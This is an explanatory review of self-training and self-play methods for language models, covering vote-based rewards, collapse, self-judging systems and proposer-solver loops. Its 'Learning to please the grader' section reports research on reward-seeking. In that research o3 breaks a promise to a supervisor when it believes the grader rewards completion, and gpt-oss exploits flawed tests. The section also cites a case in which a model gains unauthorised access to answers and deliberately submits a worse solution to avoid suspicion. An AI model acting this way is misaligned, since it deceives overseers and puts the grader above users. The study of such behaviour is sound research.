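The model improved almost as much in mathematics when trained without correct answers as when trained with them. Only the self-certainty reward improved its programming. The researchers attribute this to the reward covering the whole text, not just the final answer. These results are consistent with sharpening, but they do not show that the process can continue indefinitely.

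### When the most common answer is wrong

"Majority voting" in this research usually means choosing the model's most common answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Suppose 40% of a model's samples give the right answer to a problem, 45% agree on one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Majority voting in this sense would choose the wrong answer, while a strict majority rule would choose no winner.

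The wrong answer gets the most votes about 65% of the time with 64 samples and about 95% of the time with 1,000. When it does, GRPO gives each sample with that answer an advantage of about +1.11 and every other sample, including the correct ones, −0.90. With an answer key, the correct samples would have received +1.22.

He and colleagues worked out what happens when this continues. If p is the share of samples that give the winning answer, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best possible result of one round is

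p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of the winning answer are then multiplied by e^(1/β). A real update raises them by less. Suppose each round raises the odds by half and the wrong answer keeps winning. After five rounds, the wrong answer's share of samples has grown from 45% to 86%, and the correct answer's share has fallen from 40% to 10%. If the correct answer had started with 45%, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 86%.

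The researchers prove that if the same answer wins every vote and each update increases its share, that share approaches 100%. The theorem applies to each problem separately, so it does not rule out the improvement in votes that Zuo and colleagues observed when learning from one problem changed the answers to another.

Several 2026 papers try to make the vote safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, which would avoid the mistake shared by 45% of samples but not one shared by 80%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority may reflect a systematic bias, so such widely shared mistakes can happen. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round and corrects it by checking answers with tools, which means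 the method needs a checker again. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as lacking a formal account of when the model's own labels are reliable.

### How long the gains last

To see how far such training can go, He and colleagues compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three contests. Early on, training with the vote matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the share of samples that agreed kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings for each reward, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

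The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy.

To see what the model was learning, the researchers also trained it on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. For 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

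Training on small sets of problems was much safer: over 600 steps, 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, while 512 or more did. In one experiment, the vote was wrong on nearly all of 32 problems, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and another contest. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises its answers to a few problems without changing much overall, and they found that it drifted less from the original model when trained on fewer problems. This may explain why voting succeeded on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. It also means that the method works best with few problems to learn from, which makes it a poor basis for open-ended improvement.

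The starting model strongly affects when collapse occurs. Among seven models trained with deliberately aggressive settings, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. He et al. therefore propose the time to collapse as a quick test of a base model. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the true answers, so measuring it this way does require one.

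### Judges for open-ended tasks

A vote cannot choose the best of 64 different short stories. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues instead had a model score several of its own responses to each request. They formed a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. The method still relied on external data, because the requests were derived from an existing set of examples. Training a model on its own rankings also risks strengthening its biases. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

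Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a second model, which they call the generator, answers the question without seeing the hint. A program then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [ ln π(yₜ | question, earlier tokens) − ln π(yₜ | question, hint, earlier tokens) ].

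If the hint cuts the probability of every token from 50% to 25%, δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The proposer is rewarded for a larger δ and penalized for long hints and repeated questions. The generator then answers each question with and without the hint, and is trained to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The researchers keep only the half of the answer pairs with the lower δ, because very different answers can make training unstable.

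A large δ shows that the hint changed the model's answer, but not that it improved it, because a misleading hint can also produce a large δ. So the paper's theoretical guarantee depends on the hinted answer usually being the better one. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, and 5.21 points on AIME 2025.

J-Zero, from August 2026, has a judge but does not train it on its own scores. Chu and colleagues looked for pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. They used two kinds:

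- The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same task, because training rewards the solver for good answers and the proposer only for hard tasks.
- An answer that the system builds from solved subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer, because each subtask should be easier than the whole.

In each round, the proposer first learns to write tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores. The solver then trains to raise its scores, and the judge trains on the new pairs by lowering

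loss = −ln σ( J(better answer) − J(worse answer) ),

where J is the judge's score and σ converts the difference into a probability.

The assumed order was often wrong at first. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the answer built from subtasks only 21.1% of the time in round one and less than half the time until round four, though the figure later reached 70–80%. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time at the start, but this fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder. The order is therefore an assumption about the models' abilities, and the half that favors the answer built from subtasks failed while the solver was weak.

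J-Zero nevertheless improved in all ten rounds. R-Zero, which rewards agreement with a majority vote, and G-Zero both peaked at round two. The table gives the best average scores for systems that started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The first column covers mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second covers writing and other requests whose answers a judge has to score.

| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
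|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with its judge frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, the system kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, which supports the claim that a judge has to keep learning. But the frozen judge accounts for about 80% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 8 billion weights. Its paper is subtitled *Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy*, so human preferences entered the system through the judge's starting weights. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge, so the systems being compared also differ in how much outside information they used.

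Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run. The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 1.1 points on average. The judge improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on an independent test. It improved most, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. This is evidence that the judge was not simply learning from the solver to reward elaborate style.

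*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes MASS, a system that goes further by using one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role. Copies of the model divide up a research task. The model judges the results, revises the division of labour, and then trains on the work it ranks highest. On three test tasks, the model beat its original version in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Its agreement with stronger outside judges rose from 73% to 93%, although it had trained only on doing the tasks.

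MASS is not a closed loop, because GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks and the model could run code and use real data. Scores rose on four public research benchmarks but fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Two cycles are too few to show whether the improvement would continue, because such gains often reverse later.

### Learning to please the grader

Even with a better checker, a model may not learn what its designers want. For example, a program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs, and the checker correctly reports a pass. More generally, a model may learn to predict what earns a reward and do that, even when it conflicts with the request. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

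In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

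| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in o3's training, its honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 programming evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and o3 chose what the grader rewarded.

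Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b became more responsive to its grader's supposed preference after learning to exploit flawed tests. Its behaviour shifted towards that preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The researchers also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

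The usual remedy is to find cases where the reward and the designers' intention differ and train on them. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only teach a model more about what the grader checks. A model that correctly predicts the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the designers' intention, so training does not favor the latter.

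## Whether a model can keep setting itself useful problems

A self-training model needs a supply of problems as well as a way to score its answers. Under GRPO, it learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or always fails, so as it improves, some problems become too easy to teach it anything. Proposer-solver self-play is meant to have the model generate replacements itself.

In this method, a model acting as the proposer writes a problem. A model acting as the solver attempts it several times, and a checker or a vote scores the attempts. The solver gets a reward for right answers, and the proposer's reward depends on how hard the problem was for the solver. Both train on their rewards. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy to earn the proposer a reward, so it has to write harder ones.

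The weak point is the proposer's reward. Nobody can tell how much a model will learn from a problem without training it on that problem, so every system uses difficulty as a proxy, but a difficult problem isn't necessarily useful.

### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero, the programming system that Zhao and colleagues built, uses the same weights for both roles. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that 47 gives 11. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

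- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and has to work out the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. Here 29 is as good an answer as 47, so the Python interpreter runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- Induction: the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter also tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the examples fails.

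The proposer's prompt includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The system runs each new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives different outputs or uses certain system packages. The whole collection grew from one program that returns its input unchanged.

If a share s of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s,

or nothing if s is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the solver nearly always fails. A task solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, while one solved five times earns 0.5.

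Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model from 40.2% to 50.4% on programming and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though every training task was in programming. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6%.

That comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero, because the 48.6% model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, which is weaker at programming than the coding version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, its average works out to about 46.8%, below that of the model trained on human problems. Qwen models can also improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so results on other models matter. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from reinforcement learning on human-written problems. Self-made tasks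 did nearly as well as human ones in these tests, which is a strong result for a system trained without human problems.

Larger models gained more. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps while the other two were still improving.

### R-Zero and the half-solved problem

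*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate proposer and solver from the same base model and trains them in turn. The proposer writes questions in ordinary language, so an interpreter can't compute the answers. Instead, the solver's most common answer to each question serves as the label.

If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

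The reward is 1 at 50% agreement and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 at 90%. The formula is designed to peak where GRPO's total update for correct attempts is greatest. The proposer also loses reward for writing questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

Researchers disagree about the best difficulty. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes Prism, a system that favors problems solved 75% of the time, on the grounds that these give a steadier training signal. The table compares the three rewards, leaving out penalties for repetition and Prism's bonus for unusual topics.

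| Share of attempts that succeed or agree | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. A badly worded question with two possible readings could split those answers evenly and earn the proposer a full reward.

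The labels also become less reliable as problems get harder. Suppose the solver makes nine attempts and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. If each attempt is right 80% of the time, the vote is right 98% of the time. At 60%, this falls to 73%, and at 40% it falls to 27%. Real mistakes are usually more scattered, which makes the vote right more often, but its accuracy still falls as problems get harder. R-Zero's reward therefore steers the proposer towards questions on which the vote is unreliable, a problem that Absolute Zero avoids by using an interpreter.

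Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests and the smaller OctoThinker-3B had gained 3.65. Other groups then ran the loop for longer and found that the gains did not last.

### Repetition that the penalty misses

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 42.9 by round five. The 8-billion-weight version declined much less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

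They blame repetition that R-Zero's penalty cannot detect. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to a question type that worked in an earlier round. It also compares only wording, so it would treat a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and their wheels, even though the same pair of equations solves both. As R-Zero trained, its repetition penalty fell while broader measures of repetition rose. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

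R-Diverse keeps a record of questions from all earlier rounds. A coding model rewrites each question as a short Python program with the story removed, and a second model turns that program into a list of numbers. The proposer loses reward if the list is too close to any single earlier one, or to the earlier ones on average. Questions from earlier rounds also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

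With these changes, the 4-billion-weight model improved in every round and reached 52.6 at round five. It reached 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.5 without the comparison by program. R-Diverse still labels its questions by majority vote, so wrong labels alone cannot explain why R-Zero's performance fell so early.

GPT-4o still classed 53% of R-Diverse's later questions as repeats, down from 59%. The five rounds also gave the solver only 75 training steps, which is a short test of whether improvement can last.

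### A proposer that exploits its reward

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation: over a long run, the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that earn a high reward but teach little. They studied theorem proving in Lean, where a checker tests every proof, so this can happen even when every label is correct.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had reported something similar in R-Zero. The variety of two-word phrases in its questions fell from 35 to below 20, on the paper's scale, in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more different phrases. The questions also became harder, which the paper attributes mainly to their length and not to deeper reasoning.

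To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues built Self-Guided Self-Play, which has three roles. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively on Lean:

- The solver tries to prove a fixed list of 3,323 target problems, along with theorems that the system invents.
- The conjecturer, which is the proposer here, reads a target that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler theorem that might help.
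- The Guide scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. Its weights stay fixed during self-play.

In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented theorem. The conjecturer's reward multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

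relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the reward before rescaling is 6 × 7/8 = 5.25. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero, so a convoluted theorem earns nothing however hard it is.

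Bailey and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where C is the number of attempts generated so far, R(C) is the share of targets proved at least once, R₀ is the share at the start, and C_mid and B set the curve's position and steepness. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. For Self-Guided Self-Play, the estimated ceiling was 67.1%, which is 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning. It passed the other method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. There were 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, and Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of them within 8 million.

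After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover proves with four attempts at each (pass@4). This comparison favors the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on those targets throughout. Comparing self-play with plain reinforcement learning is more informative, because both started from the same small model.

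The experiments that removed one part at a time only partly support the paper's emphasis on the Guide. Without the Guide, the conjecturer degenerated. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. But the estimated ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%. This 1.6-point drop is small, given that refitting the curve to random halves of the data moves the ceiling by about 1.1 points, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run.

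The targets mattered more. When the conjecturer had neither the Guide nor an unsolved target to work from, it wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with plain reinforcement learning. To write useful practice problems, the conjecturer needed information about what the solver was training to prove. People supplied that information through the targets, which are formal versions of problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection that runs from school to undergraduate mathematics.

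The system had other outside help. Two other provers and GPT-5 mini filtered the target list, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 sample reviews to teach the Guide the right format. The researchers also read invented problems during a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them and revised the Guide's instructions, so part of the "self-guidance" comes from human judgement about bad problems.

### When the solver stops varying its answers

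The solver can also stall the loop. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs (its entropy). A solver that gives nearly the same answer every time will solve a problem on all eight attempts or on none, and the conjecturer gets no reward either way. When the solver succeeds on half of its attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, but only about 8% do when it succeeds on 99% of its attempts.

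Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the solver with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, scores attempts relative to their group. The solver's entropy collapsed, the conjecturer stopped learning, and self-play had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. Their preferred method trains only on correct proofs of problems the solver gets right at most half the time. With that method, entropy stayed stable and the conjecturer kept earning rewards.

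Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of narrowing in their 15-round run of R-Zero. The table gives results on 500 held-out problems, with eight solutions sampled per problem.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Unlike the loss of coverage in ordinary reinforcement learning, this is not a trade of variety for accuracy, because both fell.

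Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loop running out of new material. They measure how new each round's text is, which they call "learnable information gain". In all six methods they followed, this measure fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The six included Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, which both eventually declined, so R-Diverse's memory seems to have delayed the decline but not prevented it.

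The measure does not show which explanation is right, because text becomes predictable when a proposer repeats itself, when it settles on one way of exploiting its reward, and when the solver keeps giving the same answers. Wang and colleagues' system, ATRI, uses the measure to give extra weight to novel examples and to stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 53.6 on the mathematics tests that Li and colleagues used. Removing the stopping rule lowered the average by 2.3 points, and removing the weighting lowered it by 1.1. Adding outside problems after the loop had stopped gained a further 2.1 points.

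### Letting some outside material back in

Several systems supply outside material from the start. R-Few, proposed by Yu and colleagues, changes R-Zero by putting up to five human-written examples in the proposer's prompt. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, which is roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The solver trains on a mixture of these sampled questions and the proposer's own, with the easiest and hardest left out.

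SPICE, an earlier system from 2025, uses documents instead. Its proposer reads a passage from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the passage, so it does not need a vote for the label. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the proposer's reward is

exp( −(v − 0.25)² / 0.02 ),

where v is the variance of the solver's results. If a share p of attempts succeed, v is p(1 − p). The reward is therefore 1 at a 50% success rate and about 0.28 at 90%, which is close to R-Zero's preference.

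Yu and colleagues compare average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Training on all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

SPICE's scores come from its own paper, so small differences from them mean little. Question length and variety stayed stable in R-Few but not in R-Zero. The larger model did as well with a twentieth of the human data as with the full set, but the smaller one still did clearly better with the full set.

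Prism uses human problems only as a map. Mishra sorted about 12,500 problems from MATH into 128 groups by meaning, and the system counts how often the proposer visits each group. It multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5 exp( −visits to this group / average visits ).

Prism multiplies the basic reward for a question by six if the proposer has never visited the question's group, by 2.8 if the group has had an average number of visits, and by 1.2 if it has had three times the average. Prism had the highest accuracy on six of seven mathematics tests among the self-play systems that Mishra compared, but it rewards breadth only within the kinds of mathematics that people had already collected.

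Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the proposer write a whole environment: a program that sets up a game or a set of simulated tools, responds to each of the solver's moves and computes the reward. The proposer also writes a hint, which must not give away the exact answer. Its reward depends partly on

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

In one game about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the regret, which is the difference between the two scores, was 0.35. Regret is zero for a game that is impossible, because a hint does not help, and for a game that the solver has mastered. Unlike regret, simple difficulty rewards cannot distinguish a game that is hard but learnable from one that the solver occasionally wins by luck. The full reward gives regret a weight of 40% and gives the other 60% to a difficulty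 score that is highest when the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

For the games, each prompt to the proposer includes material drawn from 15,000 mathematics and science documents, and the system keeps a memory of earlier environments that had high regret. The main run used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The table shows its average score on eight tests outside the training games. The researchers report each version's best checkpoint on these same tests, so all the trained versions look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

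| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without the documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Proposer not trained, and no memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the variety of environments collapsed. By the researchers' measure, 100 environments were equivalent to only 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 in the full system. The proposer once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Ivison in which a proposer learned to exploit explicit rewards for diversity. In that experiment, conditioning on an outside collection of text delayed collapse longest.

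But variety was not enough. The version with documents but an untrained proposer and no memory kept all of its variety, at 70 distinct environments per 100, yet the model still ended well below where it began. This suggests that repetition doesn't fully explain why self-play fails. A proposer needs outside material to keep its problems varied, and it also has to adjust them to what the solver can currently learn. Even in the full system, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments late in training.

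### The longest runs so far

The runs are hard to compare because a "round" has no standard size. In R-Diverse, a round is 5 training steps for the proposer and 15 for the solver. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a round covers the whole target list and takes about 30,000 attempts. SPADE's main run had 400 steps, but the proposer wrote new games only every fourth step, so it produced 100 sets of games.

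| System | Length of run | Source of new problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 15 rounds | Proposer alone | Peaked at round 4 |
| R-Diverse | 5 rounds | Proposer with a memory of earlier questions | Still improving, but declined in a 15-round test |
| J-Zero | 10 rounds | Proposer, with a judge that also learns | Still improving |
| SPADE | 400 steps | Proposer with documents and a memory | Strongest late in the run |
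| Self-Guided Self-Play | More than 230 rounds | Proposer with unsolved human-derived targets | Still solving new targets |

Chu and colleagues' J-Zero shows that a loop can improve for ten rounds without a supply of human-written problems, though it began with a judge trained on human preferences. The two longest successful runs both used code to score the solver's work, and in both the proposer had to start from human-written material. That material matters for what Schaul calls coverage, the requirement that a system keep producing the kinds of problem an observer cares about. When the SPADE researchers removed the documents, the model's performance peaked near step 111, and when Bailey and colleagues removed the targets, self-play added nothing.

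The curve fitted to Self-Guided Self-Play's results also levels off, with about 1,100 of the 3,323 targets unproved however long the run continues. Some of those may be false statements that the filters missed. Bailey and colleagues expect that proving the rest would require the Guide to learn too, because the kinds of practice problem that help will change as the solver improves.

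## Which knowledge can be computed and which must be observed

Self-play between language models usually starts from weights already trained on human text, so it can't show what computation alone provides. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* is a cleaner test because Cowsik and colleagues started both networks from random weights.

### Learning from programs that a network writes

One network writes short programs, a simple machine runs them, and a second network learns to predict the output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. The machine has a row of one-byte memory cells and a pointer to the current cell. Eight instructions move the pointer left or right, add or subtract 1, start or end a loop, and read or write a byte. The machine is universal, meaning it could carry out any computation given enough memory and time. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common combinations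 of instructions, such as clearing a cell.

The program +[.++] adds 1 to an empty cell, then repeats a loop that writes out the cell's value and adds 2. The loop ends only if the cell reaches zero, but this cell always holds an odd number, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps, so even an untrained network can write programs that run.

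The predictor trains with the ordinary next-token loss, with bytes as its tokens. The program-writer trains by reinforcement learning, and each program earns

r = | Σ P × g × (θ_past − θ_now) |,

where the sum runs over all the predictor's weights. For each weight, g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on the program's output would rise if the weight increased. θ_now is the weight's current value, θ_past is its value after half as many rounds, and P is a scaling factor.

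Suppose the predictor has only two weights, P is 1 for both, and the weights have moved from (0, 0) to (2, 1) since the halfway round. A program with gradients (−3, −1) scores |(−3)(−2) + (−1)(−1)| = 7. Training moves weights against the gradient, so this program would push them further in roughly the same direction. A program with gradients (1, −2) scores |−2 + 2| = 0, because it would push them at right angles to that direction. Output that the predictor already predicts well also scores low, since its gradients are close to zero.

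Most other methods reward proposers for difficulty. This formula instead estimates whether a program would contribute to learning already under way. Because it takes an absolute value, it also rewards programs that would move the weights in the opposite direction.

### Results on real data

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the predictor on real data that it hadn't been trained on, all converted to bytes. They measured its loss in bits per byte, where lower is better and a predictor that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8. The table shows results for predictors with 1 million weights. One version replaced the program-writer with uniformly random programs, and another kept the program-writer but shuffled the rewards among the programs.

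| Data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Formal mathematics | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Small colour images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so a predictor that had learned only that would score 3 bits per byte. Training on random programs brought the predictor to about that level, while with self-play it learned to exploit further patterns. The result on text is still poor by ordinary standards. The GPT-2-size model described earlier had a loss of 2.99 per token, which is roughly 1 bit per byte if a token averages four characters.

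Cowsik and colleagues point out that shuffling the rewards makes the results much worse, so it matters which programs earn them. But the shuffled version still achieved about three-quarters of self-play's advantage over random programs on web text, and more than a third on images. Much of the benefit of having a program-writer therefore doesn't depend on rewarding the right programs.

They also tried the most direct reward, the actual fall in the predictor's loss on each program after training. It did worse, at 7.40 on web text, partly because some runs became unstable. Removing the absolute value improved the result on web text to 5.06 but worsened the results on DNA, audio and images.

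### How the loss falls with more computation

With more computation, the loss on real data followed a power law,

L(C) = A × C⁻ᵇ + E,

where C is the computation spent on self-play, E is the level the loss approaches, and b sets how fast it gets there. The table compares b with published values for models trained directly on the same kind of data.

| Data | b for self-play | b for direct training |
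|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

For web text, ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the remaining gap between the loss and E, and halving the gap takes about 280 times as much. The loss from self-play approaches a higher E than the loss from training on real text, so a larger b does not make self-play better.

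Fixed random programs improved the predictor much more slowly. The researchers drew 164 million of them and found 1,526 that print arithmetic sequences like the odd numbers, but none that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. At 1,024 new programs per round, random drawing would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of these four kinds. The trained program-writer had found all four by round 512.

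Another comparison used random formal grammars, sets of rules that generate nested strings somewhat like sentences. Training on these strings worked better than self-play for text and code, but much worse for images, music and speech. A designer who knows what kind of structure the data will have can do better than the open search of self-play, at least at this scale.

The predictor also learned to pick up new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In one task, it saw pairs of numbers followed by their sums and had to give the sum of a new pair. It first guessed common bytes and then copied earlier ones. After about four examples, it began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and by eight examples it was also getting the upper half right. It reached almost 100% accuracy on reversing strings, looking up entries in a list and tracking a stack of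 stored values. The model trained on grammars did well only on the look-up task, and the one trained on random programs showed little sign of this ability.

Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training. The researchers continued training a 24-million-weight predictor on ordinary data and compared it with an identical network started from random weights. The self-play version needed 35% fewer tokens to finish learning from environmental sounds (320 million instead of 496 million) and 28% fewer for images. The final difference in loss was small, so self-play mainly made learning faster, and the comparison excludes the computation used for self-play.

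All the models had fewer than 25 million weights and could read about 4,000 bytes at a time, so these trends may not hold for models of useful size. Real data also influenced the choice of settings. Picking the best of 100 runs by their loss on real data adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information, but a few bits can have a large effect. Reversing the sign of the reward, a one-bit change, raised the loss on web text from 5.34 to 10.62, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

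### Contingent information and universal structure

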